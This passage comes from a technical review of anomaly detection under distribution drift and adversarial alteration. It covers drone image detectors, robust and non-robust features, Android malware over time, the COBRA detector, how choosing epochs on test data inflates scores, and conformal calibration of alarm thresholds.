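*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides, that web data are less likely to cover. In ACR's comparison on organs, which fits that advice, the CLIP detector did little better than chance. But RADIOlogy's score of 0.973 on head and brain scans could come from better features or from medical images in its pretraining data, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

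Models pretrained only on synthetic tables largely avoid the problem, because their pretraining contains no real fraud or intrusions. A convincing test for images would need photographs of a kind of defect absent from the pretraining data, taken after those data were collected.

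## How drift and deliberate attacks combine

A detector may miss an anomaly because its kind was absent from training, or because someone altered it slightly to look normal. An attacker can exploit both weaknesses by altering an anomaly of a new kind. If the two weaknesses had the same cause, one remedy might reduce both. A detector that relied less on fragile details in its training data might resist alterations and also learn a better description of what is normal.

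### Two directions of attack

An anomaly detector gives only two answers, so an attacker can aim for only one wrong answer on each input. They can alter an anomaly so that it passes as normal, which lowers recall, or alter a normal input so that it raises an alarm, which increases the false positive rate. An attacker has more choice against an image classifier with 1,000 classes, where they can aim for any of 999 wrong answers for each picture.

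Making an anomaly look normal is harder than making a normal input look anomalous. An attacker can push a normal input out of the region that the detector accepts in any direction, but has to move an anomaly into that region, which may be small. Lau and colleagues therefore describe attacks on normal data as untargeted and attacks on anomalies as targeted.

The earlier one-dimensional example shows how alterations and drift differ. Normal data follow N(0,1). The classifier trained on anomalies around 4 accepts everything below 2, and the normal-only rule accepts inputs between −2.28 and 2.28. Suppose an attacker can move any input by up to 1 in either direction.

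| Measure | Classifier, no attack | Classifier, attacked | Normal-only rule, no attack | Normal-only rule, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 16% | 2.3% | 20% |
| Recall on anomalies around 4 | 98% | 84% | 96% | 76% |
| Recall on anomalies around −4 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 96% | 76% |

On normal data and known anomalies, the classifier withstands the attack better than the normal-only rule. But it misses the unseen anomalies around −4 even when nobody alters them. An input at −4 is six units from the classifier's boundary, so no small alteration would change the wrong answer. A detector can therefore be robust to small alterations without recognising new kinds of anomaly.

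### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Real detectors compute many features of an input, and an attacker may be able to reverse some more easily than others. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) built a theory of adversarial examples on this difference, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to anomaly detection. A feature f is a function that turns a picture x into a number, such as the output of one unit near the end of a neural network. The correct label y is +1 for a drone and −1 for anything else.

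A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the most damaging alteration δ that the attacker can make within a set limit:

average of [lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average becomes negative under attack, so it points to the wrong class.

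Suppose one feature responds to rotors and has a value of 2 for drones and −2 for other objects. Another responds to a faint texture and has values of 0.2 and −0.2. Both features are useful, but if an attacker can shift either value by 0.5, the worst-case average is 1.5 for the rotor feature and −0.3 for the texture feature, so only the rotor feature is robust.

According to Ilyas and colleagues, networks learn fragile, or non-robust, features like this texture because the features help with the task, and adversarial examples exist because an attacker can reverse those features. The features are real patterns in the data, even though people cannot see or make sense of them. Li, Wang and colleagues re-examined the theory under several ways of training in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Lau and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that non-robust features transfer poorly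 to other tasks.

Both averages depend on which pictures they cover, so drift can change whether a feature is useful. For example, a feature could be 1 for objects without wings and −1 for objects with wings. It separates drones from the birds, eagles and airliners in the training set, and it is robust because slightly changing the brightness of some pixels can't remove a wing. But a jeep has no wings either, so the feature counts it as a drone. A fragile texture that occurs only in drones might distinguish them from jeeps better. The definitions therefore don't determine whether robust features help with unseen anomalies, which only experiments can show.

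### Drones against familiar and unfamiliar objects

Lau and colleagues tested both weaknesses in the same detectors. They built each detector on an image encoder already trained on ImageNet and trained only the final layers, which follow the closed-boundary design. They compared three small encoders, because cameras that watch the sky may have little computing power: MobileNetV3-small with 3 million parameters, EfficientNetB0 with 5.3 million and ResNet18 with 11 million.

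Of the seven unseen classes, vultures and airships were close to the training anomalies. Cranes and jeeps differed from them in subject, aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10 differed in image source, and trucks from CIFAR-10 differed in both. Lau and colleagues trained each detector three times and measured average precision with drones as the target. All three encoders scored well above chance on every class. On the known bird class, where chance was 0.256, EfficientNetB0 scored 0.966 and ResNet18 scored 0.975. Scores were generally higher on known classes than on unseen ones, and varied less between runs.

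Performance tended to fall with drift, most on cranes and jeeps. Lau and colleagues conclude that a change of subject reduces performance more than a change of image source, and that the detectors may not have learned well what a drone is. MobileNetV3, the smallest encoder, got worse with both kinds of change. The other two did better on the CIFAR-10 classes, though results varied somewhat between runs.

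The trucks complicate this conclusion. They differ from the training anomalies in both subject and source, so they should be at least as hard to detect as jeeps, but Lau and colleagues report that detection was worse for cranes and jeeps than for the CIFAR-10 classes. The detector may have rejected the trucks because their images are blurrier than the drone pictures, without recognising anything about their subject. Cranes and jeeps are a better test of a new subject because low resolution doesn't set them apart.

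The encoders' pretraining had also included the ImageNet pictures used in the test, which could have inflated the scores on vultures, airships, cranes and jeeps. Lau and colleagues point out that this cannot explain why cranes and jeeps scored worst, since any advantage from pretraining should have raised their scores. An unfamiliar subject may therefore have a larger effect than the experiment suggests.

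### The same detectors under attack

Lau and colleagues then altered the test pictures, using full knowledge of each detector. They limited how much any pixel could change, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Researchers commonly use a limit of 4/255, or about 1.6% of the scale, because changes that small are hard to see. They had only a mild effect on the drone detectors, so Lau and colleagues raised the limit to 0.25. The table gives average precision under this stronger attack.

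| Test class | Chance | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNetB0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (known) | 0.256 | 0.309 | 0.264 | 0.484 |
| Bald eagles (known) | 0.355 | 0.424 | 0.370 | 0.568 |
| Airliners (known) | 0.344 | 0.417 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
| Airships | 0.236 | 0.296 | 0.306 | 0.482 |
| Cranes | 0.248 | 0.327 | 0.284 | 0.470 |
| Jeeps | 0.245 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.494 |
| Trucks | 0.250 | 0.335 | 0.370 | 0.511 |
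| All classes together | 0.035 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.173 |

The attack brought MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetB0 close to chance on most classes. ResNet18 stayed above chance, but its score on birds fell by half. Drift made little difference under attack, with ResNet18 scoring between 0.21 and 0.27 above chance on every class in the table, whether or not the class had appeared in training. Training examples of birds and airliners improved detection on unattacked pictures, but that advantage disappeared under attack.

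Drift may still affect how easily an attacker can fool a detector. Once an attack is strong enough to push most scores towards chance, any difference between known and unseen classes would be hard to see. A more informative test would find the smallest alteration that fools the detector on each class. If jeeps needed smaller alterations than birds, drift would be making the detector easier to fool.

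Differences between the encoders also hint that the two weaknesses may be separate. EfficientNetB0 and ResNet18 both handled the low-resolution classes better than MobileNetV3, but EfficientNetB0 was no better than MobileNetV3 under attack. With only three encoders and three runs each, this is suggestive at most.

The size of the attack matters even more, because its limit of 0.25 is about 16 times the common one. Suppose a drone has a brightness of 0.3 against a sky of 0.8. The attacker can raise the drone to 0.55 and lower the sky to 0.55, leaving a plain grey picture in which a person could not find the drone either. A detector could fail on such pictures even if it had learned robust features, because the attack can destroy those too. The result is therefore weak evidence for Lau and colleagues' inference that the detectors had learned non-robust features.

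They suggest that the detectors resisted small alterations because telling one class from everything else is easier than telling many classes apart. Results from other detectors do not support this. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, limited alterations to 2/255 for high-resolution images and 4/255 for low-resolution ones. The mean AUROC of Deep SVDD over ten image collections fell from 0.673 to 0.041, so after the attack it almost always ranked normal images as more anomalous than anomalies. In the drone experiment, the search for alterations also took steps larger than the whole change allowed at 4/255, so a finer search might have found more damaging alterations.

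### Training on relabelled pictures

To find out whether fragile features help with the task, Lau and colleagues adapted a test by Ilyas and colleagues. They gave every picture a random new label, "drone" or "not a drone", and altered the picture so that the detector's output moved towards that label. A picture might still look like a bird but have the label "drone" and contain whatever fragile pattern the detector associates with drones. They then trained a new model on the altered pictures and new labels.

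The new labels are random, so the visible subject gives no information about them. If the new model predicts them better than chance, it must be using the patterns that the alterations added. The table gives average precision on altered pictures of drones and airliners that were kept out of training, where chance is 0.5.

| Encoder | Changes up to 0.5 | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
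| MobileNetV3 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.811 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.494 | 0.484 | 0.647 |
| ResNet18 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.843 |

With the two larger limits, the new models were almost perfect for MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 and no better than chance for EfficientNetB0. Lau and colleagues conclude that fragile features are sometimes useless for the detector's task, contrary to what Ilyas and colleagues found for ordinary classification. They also conclude that a feature's usefulness does not depend on the encoder's size or its robustness to attack, because EfficientNetB0 was the middle-sized encoder and the most robust encoder had useful features.

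The last column of the table weakens the first conclusion. At the common limit of 4/255, the EfficientNetB0 model also scored above chance. The features appeared useless only when the alterations were far too large to count as small. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn any picture into plain grey.

A score of 0.99 also does not show that a feature is useful for finding real drones. The same detector guided the alterations in the training and test pictures, so the new model may have learned only to recognise the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their new model on unaltered pictures, where it still did well. Lau and colleagues applied this stricter test to the models trained on the largest alterations, and the patterns were useless for all three encoders. Average precision over all classes was 0.034 for MobileNetV3, 0.035 for EfficientNetB0 and 0.039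 for ResNet18, compared with 0.035 for chance.

Smaller alterations gave mixed results on unaltered pictures. With a limit of 4/255, the model based on ResNet18 scored 0.496 on birds, almost twice the chance level, while the one based on EfficientNetB0 scored 0.268, barely above chance. Only the ResNet18 result fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues.

One of the models trained on ResNet18's relabelled pictures also helps to explain the result for trucks. Its training labels were unrelated to what the pictures showed, yet it scored 0.66 to 0.68 on unaltered aeroplanes, birds and trucks from CIFAR-10. It scored only 0.17 on jeeps, where chance is 0.245. The similar scores on the three CIFAR-10 classes suggest that it separated them from drones by something those pictures share, such as their low resolution.

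EfficientNetB0 may have scored at chance because it gave every picture the same score, rather than because its features were useless. On unaltered pictures, the model trained on the largest alterations matched chance to three decimal places for every class, with no variation between its three runs, as happens when a model's score is constant. The altered pictures may have contained nothing to learn, or training may have failed, as it did for the networks of ball units in Lau and colleagues' work on network attacks. The drone detector also ends in a ball unit. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

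Three encoders are also too few to show that usefulness is unrelated to size or robustness. They differ in design as well as size, and if one of the three is an exception by chance, it will be the middle-sized one a third of the time.

### Fragile features in medical images

A more conventional version of the relabelling test supports the original theory. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran it on five collections of medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, with a limit of 4/255 and unaltered test images. Their models chose between familiar classes, such as types of tissue, rather than flagging anomalies. A model trained only on fragile features reached a balanced accuracy of 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest images for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so a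 common class does not dominate it.

Mouton and colleagues also trained models to rely less on fragile features. This approach, called adversarial training, includes altered images in training. Their version minimises:

error on original images + β × difference between the model's outputs for original and altered images

A larger β gives more weight to keeping the output stable, and here it was set to 5. The models were then tested on ordinary images and on images deliberately degraded by, for example, blur, noise or altered contrast.

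| Collection | Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides | Degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans | Degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five collections, but made the models much better at classifying degraded images in every collection except pneumonia. The adversarially trained models also classified 57% to 74% of deliberately altered images correctly, while the ordinary models got almost none right.

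These results suggest that an anomaly detector with robust features may still recognise a familiar anomaly when drift from a new scanner or poor lighting changes how it looks. They provide little evidence about new kinds of anomaly, because a blurred tissue slide still belongs to one of the training classes. Mouton and colleagues also used only 32 by 32 pixel images and a single network design. They did not try training directly on blurred and noisy images, which might have given some of the same benefit without adversarial training.

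### Twelve years of Android apps

In real use, drift and attacks can both build up over time. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* measures both in Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The data include about 78,000 apps run on real phones and 64,000 run on emulators (programs that imitate a phone). Seven kinds of classifier learned to separate malware from harmless apps. One version of each used 166 declared features, such as the permissions an app requests, and another used counts of how often the running app made each of 288 system calls.

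The study compares three ways of training and testing:

- train and test on apps from the same year
- train on one year and test on other years without updating the classifier
- train on all the years up to a given date and test on later ones

It measures accuracy on unaltered apps, accuracy on altered apps, and attack success, which is the share of correct answers that an alteration reverses. The alterations changed only a few features of each app. The researchers changed the numbers that describe an app, not the app itself, so some altered versions might not work as real programs.

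As the gap between training and test years grew, accuracy under attack fell further below its level when both were from the same year. The rank correlation between the gap and this drop ranged from 0.56 to 0.76 across the four combinations of data and features. The study describes this as an association rather than proof that drift makes classifiers easier to attack.

Even the association can mislead, because the fall has two parts:

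fall in accuracy under attack = fall in ordinary accuracy + growth in the damage done by the attack

Accuracy under attack can fall over time because of ordinary drift or because the attack does more damage. Only the second bears on whether weakness to drift and weakness to attack are linked. For system calls on emulators, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 0.180 when classifiers were not updated. In the later years, the attack lowered accuracy only from 0.743 to 0.728, so its damage cannot have grown by more than 0.015, and at least 0.165 of the fall came from ordinary drift. On real phones, ordinary drift accounted for at least 0.160 of the 0.169 fall. A strong correlation for these features therefore mostly confirms that old classifiers get worse.

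The attack was far more effective against declared features, with accuracy on emulator apps falling from 0.807 to 0.498 when the classifier had no updates. In several settings, especially with classifiers trained on the earliest years, accuracy fell faster under attack than it did ordinarily, so drift may have increased vulnerability there. But the median ratio of attack success in later years to attack success in the same year was 1.015 on emulators and 0.999 on real phones. In a typical case, an attack on an outdated classifier was about as likely to reverse a correct answer as an attack on a current one.

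Retraining on accumulated data did not reliably help. The table compares classifiers trained on one year with classifiers trained on every year so far.

| Apps and features | Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, declared features | One year | 0.807 | 0.498 | 22.2% |
| Emulator, declared features | All years so far | 0.827 | 0.563 | 25.6% |
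| Real phones, declared features | One year | 0.861 | 0.596 | 18.2% |
| Real phones, declared features | All years so far | 0.874 | 0.615 | 23.6% |
| Emulator, system calls | One year | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.3% |
| Emulator, system calls | All years so far | 0.605 | 0.572 | 3.1% |
| Real phones, system calls | One year | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.2% |
| Real phones, system calls | All years so far | 0.693 | 0.666 | 2.6% |

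Retraining raised accuracy with declared features and lowered it with system calls, whether or not there was an attack. Attack success was higher after retraining in all four comparisons, although the study's text describes it as lower. Training only on the three most recent years did not solve the problem either. On real phones with declared features, this approach gave an accuracy under attack of 0.530, lower than with no updates.

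The two measures of damage are also hard to reconcile. If an attack reversed 22.2% of correct answers, accuracy should fall from 0.807 to about 0.63, not 0.498. The averages may cover different cases, so small differences between rows deserve little weight. The study also tried a second attack, but rounding the features back to valid values undid most of its changes. The researchers rightly don't count that attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

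The changes over these years include new harmless apps as well as new malware, so the results do not isolate adversarial drift. But they suggest that updating a classifier to keep up with drift does not also protect it from deliberate alterations. Yang, Lie and Papernot show in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that opponents can also attack separate drift alarms, so these alarms are not a complete safeguard.

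### Detectors trained to withstand alterations

Adversarial training is harder for a detector trained only on normal data than for a classifier. To separate normal data from anomalies under attack, the detector needs altered examples of both, but it has no anomalies to alter. COBRA, a detector by Mirzaei and colleagues, solves this by making synthetic anomalies from normal images. It applies at least two severe distortions to each image in random order, such as shuffling its parts, erasing a region or blurring it heavily.

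A distorted image may still look normal, because some distortions, such as rotating a round bottle top, change very little. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore train a separate network on the normal images and estimate how common each distorted image's features are among normal images. They keep a distorted image as a synthetic anomaly only if it is less typical than about 95% of normal images. Otherwise, they distort it again.

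COBRA then uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related images close together and others far apart. The usual version pushes every image away from every other, including one intact hazelnut from another. This spreads the normal data out and can narrow the gap between normal data and anomalies. COBRA adds a term that pushes each normal image away from its own distorted version, and it pulls each image towards slightly altered copies of itself. Training minimises the loss L under the most damaging alteration within the limit ε:

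average over images of [highest value of L(x + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε]

The trained detector gives a high anomaly score to any image that is unlike every normal training image. The table gives AUROC before and after an attack on both normal images and anomalies. ZARND, an earlier detector, also uses adversarial training, while PatchCore and Transformaly do not.

| Detector | MVTec, unaltered | MVTec, attacked | Ten other collections, unaltered | Ten other collections, attacked |
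|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.072 | 0.759 | 0.031 |
| Transformaly | 0.885 | 0.022 | 0.881 | 0.041 |
| ZARND | 0.716 | 0.301 | 0.804 | 0.397 |
| COBRA | 0.891 | 0.751 | 0.841 | 0.658 |

PatchCore finds unseen defects in ordinary MVTec photographs almost perfectly, but small alterations reverse its ranking. A method can therefore have good zero-shot generalisation without being robust. COBRA is far more robust than the other three, but it scores much lower than PatchCore on unaltered MVTec photographs.

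Some of COBRA's scores under attack are probably too high. On carpets, its AUROC was 0.607 on unaltered photographs and 0.849 on attacked ones, and on handwritten digits it rose from 0.928 to 0.964. An attacker would have done better by leaving the pictures unaltered, so the search for damaging alterations must have failed in these cases. The search may have missed damaging alterations elsewhere too. On ImageNet, for example, COBRA scored 0.570 under the main attack but 0.536 under another. COBRA's lead over ZARND is probably too large for such errors to explain all of it.

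COBRA's training includes no real anomalies, so its score on unaltered images measures how well it catches unseen kinds, although some of the distortions used in training may resemble real defects. Adversarial training made it somewhat worse at this task. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced adversarial training with ordinary training and kept the rest of the method, mean AUROC on unaltered images rose from 0.841 to 0.907.

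Better synthetic anomalies, by contrast, improved detection on both unaltered and attacked images. Across four datasets, a version of COBRA without synthetic anomalies had a mean AUROC of 0.728 on unaltered images and 0.413 under attack. With them, it reached 0.878 and 0.710. On MVTec alone, the score under attack rose from 0.108 to 0.751. The choice of distortion mattered a great deal. Under attack on MVTec, using rotated images as the anomalies gave only 0.129, while cutting and pasting patches gave 0.708.

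The evidence so far suggests that making a detector robust to altered inputs does not by itself help it catch new kinds of anomaly, and can make it modestly worse at doing so. Robustness can help when familiar subjects appear under poorer conditions, as in the medical images. Training on synthetic anomalies can reduce a detector's weakness to both altered inputs and new kinds of anomaly, because it exposes the detector to inputs outside the normal class, which adversarial training alone does not.

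The performance lost by making a detector robust may depend on how much data an engineer has. *Intriguing properties of robust classification* (2025) finds that ordinary classifiers benefit from faint patterns in the data that robust classifiers cannot use, and that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. A factory with a few hundred photographs may therefore lose more performance than COBRA's average suggests, and it would gain little if nobody has a reason to tamper with the photographs. The operator of a drone detector has more reason to accept the loss, because someone flying a drone into restricted airspace may try to disguise it.

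## Testing and updating a detector when future anomalies are unknown

Researchers cannot test a detector on anomalies that have not yet occurred, so they usually leave some labelled classes out of training and test on those instead. Akhi did this with types of attack on a prompt filter. The result depends heavily on which classes are left out. Yao and colleagues, for example, found different results for anomalies close to normal data and anomalies far from it.

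A detector's test results also depend on how many classes are missing from training. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, tested a detector on network traffic that included seven attack scenarios. They removed randomly chosen classes from training and measured how well the detector separated inputs of those classes from everything else. When the number of missing classes rose from two to four, its F-score fell from 0.942 to 0.813 and its recall from 0.921 to 0.793. A test with only two missing classes would have overstated how well the detector performs on a network where new attacks are common.

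### What held-out classes leave out

Held-out classes are not a random sample of future anomalies. Like the training anomalies, they are kinds that somebody noticed and labelled, and that the dataset's makers chose to include. A good score on them may therefore be weak evidence that a detector will find the anomalies that are hardest to notice.

Some of the "anomalies" held out for testing are ordinary records that have been relabelled. Many tests use graphs, which are collections of records joined by links, such as products that people buy together. Researchers often create anomalies in these graphs by relabelling the smallest ordinary classes, such as a minor product category. The members of such a class resemble each other, whereas real frauds may have little in common.

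Engineers choose a detector's settings using a validation set, which they keep apart from the training and test data. This set can contain only known anomalies, because any kind of anomaly used to choose the settings no longer counts as unseen. The settings that work best on the validation set may therefore work poorly on other kinds.

Testing a detector on data in date order avoids some of these problems, because new kinds of anomaly then appear in the test when they appeared in reality. Kantchelian and colleagues recommended this in 2013 for malicious software. According to Baqazi's summary, they split a collection in mid-April, with 60,000 malicious programs in each period, and concluded that researchers should keep the order of arrival instead of mixing dates at random.

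The labels need dates as well. A program that experts now recognise as malicious may have had no label, or the wrong one, when it first appeared. Training on today's label would give the detector information that its operator lacked at the time. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) addressed this by using dated samples and dated labels covering two and a half years. *CITADEL* (2025), a malware detector designed for drift, uses a much longer record, with about a million Android apps and 1,380 malware families from 2013 to 2025.

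### How choosing on the test set inflates scores

A neural network's performance on unseen anomalies can rise and fall from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. Researchers who report the epoch with the best test score are choosing it with labels that no operator would have, and they also benefit from luck. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.80 at every epoch, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of ten independent measurements will average about 0.83.

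Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this practice in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, a preregistered audit of graph anomaly detectors. They compared two recent detectors, DEMO and NSReg, with their own, OUTPOST. All three trained for 400 epochs on the same data splits, with ten runs for each main comparison. The training data contained 50 anomalies of one known class, and the validation data 30 more of that class. On graphs with several anomaly classes, each class served in turn as the known one.

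The researchers scored every run under two rules. The first takes the highest test score from any epoch. The second takes the test score at the epoch with the highest validation AUROC, a choice an operator could also make. The last column of the table shows how much the first rule raised OUTPOST's AUROC.

| Graph | Anomalies | Leader at best test epoch | Leader at best validation epoch | Increase for OUTPOST |
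|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Relabelled classes | DEMO, 0.888 | NSReg, 0.793 | 0.079 |
| Computers | Relabelled classes | OUTPOST, 0.851 | NSReg, 0.785 | 0.080 |
| CS | Relabelled classes | OUTPOST, 0.984 | OUTPOST, 0.939 | 0.045 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Relabelled classes | NSReg, 0.653 | NSReg, 0.630 | 0.017 |
| Yelp | Real fraud | OUTPOST, 0.745 | OUTPOST, 0.743 | 0.002 |
| Amazon | Real fraud | NSReg, 0.959 | NSReg, 0.954 | 0.011 |
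| T-Finance | Real fraud | NSReg, 0.924 | NSReg, 0.916 | 0.014 |

Under the best-test rule, OUTPOST and NSReg each led on three graphs and DEMO on one. Under the validation rule, NSReg led on five and OUTPOST on two. These changes of leader rest on small differences. On Photo, NSReg led OUTPOST by only 0.002 under the validation rule, well within the variation between runs. The inflation is better established. On the three small graphs with relabelled classes, it was larger than almost all the differences between detectors.

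On Photo, the increase was 0.178 when Hossain and colleagues counted only the unseen classes. Some of this increase is luck, but the validation anomalies all came from the known class, so the epoch that suited them may not have suited the unseen classes. The audit's three fraud graphs each have only one class of anomaly, so they cannot be used to test whether the same happens with real fraud.

Hossain and colleagues recorded 40 predictions before the runs that tested them, and stated what outcome would prove each one wrong. They confirmed 17 and falsified 12, and the rest had mixed results or were superseded. Several of the failed predictions were about their own detector, which makes selective reporting less likely. But they did not record a prediction that the selection rule would change which detector ranked first, so that finding is supported by the matched comparison and not by the preregistration.

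Choosing settings on a validation set can also be unreliable with too few runs. The audit's tuning rule treated a difference of more than 0.002 in mean validation AUROC over three runs as real, but the standard error of such a difference was 0.004 to 0.008. The researchers repeated three of the choices with ten runs, which confirmed only one. They recommend reporting scores under both rules and rerunning rival detectors instead of copying published numbers. NSReg, for example, scored 0.037 to 0.097 higher in their runs than in earlier publications.

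### Setting a threshold from normal data

An operator with no examples of future anomalies can still set a threshold that limits false alarms. The standard method, conformal calibration, needs a set of normal inputs that the detector did not train on. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the rule. If there are n calibration scores and a new input has the score s, then:

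p = (number of calibration scores at or above s + 1) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is no higher than the target false positive rate, α.

Suppose an operator has 99 normal scores and a target false alarm rate of 5%. The detector flags an input if at most four of the 99 scores are at least as high as the input's score, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. The input must therefore score above the 95th smallest score. If the new input is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags inputs in the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%, or lower if scores can tie.

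The argument assumes that the new normal inputs and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the detector.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For 90% of sets of 99 scores, the false positive rate lies between about 2% and 9%. With 999 scores, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe corrections that give a guarantee for the particular set in use but reduce recall somewhat.

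Conformal calibration does not guarantee any level of recall. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the 5% false-alarm target and catch 5% of anomalies. The classifier in the one-dimensional example, trained on anomalies around 4, would also meet the target while missing almost every anomaly around −4.

A low false positive rate can still produce many false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector that checks a system every ten seconds, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, it will raise a false alarm about once every three hours during normal operation.

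When many inputs arrive together, an operator may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, where α is the target share. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated this on space shuttle data with a target of 20%, and found that 18% of alarms were false and recall was 99%.

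This procedure makes it hard to catch the first case of a new anomaly. Among 10,000 inputs, with a target of 10%, a lone anomaly is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.00001. With n calibration scores, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), so the operator would need at least 99,999 scores. If ten equally extreme anomalies arrived together, 9,999 would be enough.

### When normal data are scarce or shift

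A new production line may have only a few normal photographs. With four calibration scores, p is always at least 0.2, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm target would never raise an alarm.

A detector can exceed even an achievable target for false positives once it is in use. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) calibrated a detector with four clean photographs of each product and a target false positive rate of 20%, then added random noise to the test photographs. On MVTec, the rate rose to 34.1%, the worst result among the conditions they tested. On VisA, it stayed below the target under the same noise, so an operator cannot assume that a change in conditions will always have the same effect. Thai and Nguyen's method uses the same four photographs for both training and calibration, so the exact guarantee did not apply even before they added noise.

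One alternative is to borrow normal photographs of other products, but thousands of photographs of a few products are weak evidence about the next product. Suppose a threshold produces no false alarms on any of n products. If the average false positive rate across products were really α, and each product had either constant false alarms or none, this lucky result would have probability:

(1 − α)ⁿ

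For 95% confidence that the average is at most α, this probability must be no more than 0.05. This requires at least 14 products when α is 20%, 29 when it is 10% and 59 when it is 5%. Thai and Nguyen had only three or four products left for this check after using the others to propose thresholds, and none of their 960 configurations yielded a usable threshold. Fewer products could be enough under stronger assumptions about how products vary.

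Some shifts are easier to correct because the operator can reweight the calibration data. Suppose 10% of a drone camera's calibration pictures show dusk, but half of the pictures it takes in use do. The operator can give each dusk calibration picture five times its original weight and each daylight one about 0.56 times. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works if the weights are right and what counts as normal under each condition stays the same. Reweighting cannot correct for a drone model that is absent from the calibration pictures.

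### Alarms that signal drift

A single high score may be an isolated anomaly, but a run of them suggests that the detector's data have changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe accumulating this evidence with a conformal martingale, a number that starts at 1 and, in one version, is multiplied by 0.5/√p after each input, where p is the input's p-value. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1. Three inputs in a row with p = 0.01 would each multiply the martingale by 5, raising it from 1 to 125.

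If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts. This guarantee requires p to remain valid throughout the sequence, which a fixed calibration set may only approximate. The total tends to shrink during long quiet periods, which delays the alarm when a change comes. Versions that restart the total respond faster.

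An alarm based on a detector's own scores can miss the same anomalies as the detector. In the one-dimensional example, the classifier gives anomalies around −4 lower scores than nearly all normal data, so their p is close to 1 and each one lowers the total.

Monitoring the inputs directly could reveal such anomalies if there were enough of them, but it also picks up harmless changes. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that the resulting false alarms waste labels and make operators distrust the system. Their earlier method instead counts inputs close to the classifier's boundary, where a change is more likely to cause errors, so it would overlook inputs at −4, which are far from the boundary. Opponents may also attack the alarm itself, as Yang and colleagues showed.

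Operators must also decide how many inputs to examine at once. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that smaller batches reveal drift sooner but are noisier. If a detector normally flags 5% of inputs, the share flagged in a batch of 100 typically varies by about 2.2 percentage points through chance. In a batch of 10,000 it varies by about 0.2 points, but the batch takes a hundred times as long to collect.

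### Turning new anomalies into classes

Kantchelian and colleagues proposed in 2013 that detectors should evolve continuously and that human experts should do more than label examples. According to Baqazi, the Kantchelian design trains a separate classifier for each malware family and combines the results, so an engineer can add a family without changing the other classifiers. Lists of known malicious and known harmless programs override the classifiers, so an expert's correction takes effect immediately.

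The lists work only for programs that an expert has already judged, and each family's classifier may miss other families. False alarms can also add up. If 100 classifiers each flag a different 0.1% of harmless programs, together they flag 10%.

Kuppa and Le-Khac automate the discovery of new classes:

1. Train a network to compress each input to 32 numbers, keeping inputs of the same class close together and different classes apart.
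2. Represent each known class by the average of its members.
3. Measure the distance from each new input to these averages, and mark the input as drifted if it is too far from all of them.
4. Accumulate the drifted inputs until their combined shift passes a preset threshold, then create a new class with its own average.
5. Retrain the network with the new class included.

With two classes missing from the network traffic, the method had an F-score of 0.942, against 0.897 for CADE, an earlier detector that also compares inputs with known classes. With four missing, the lead grew from 0.045 to 0.109. This is evidence that the method can notice unfamiliar inputs, but an analyst still has to decide whether a new group is an attack or a new form of normal traffic. Grouping reduces that work because the analyst can inspect a few members of each group instead of every input.

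### The cost of labels

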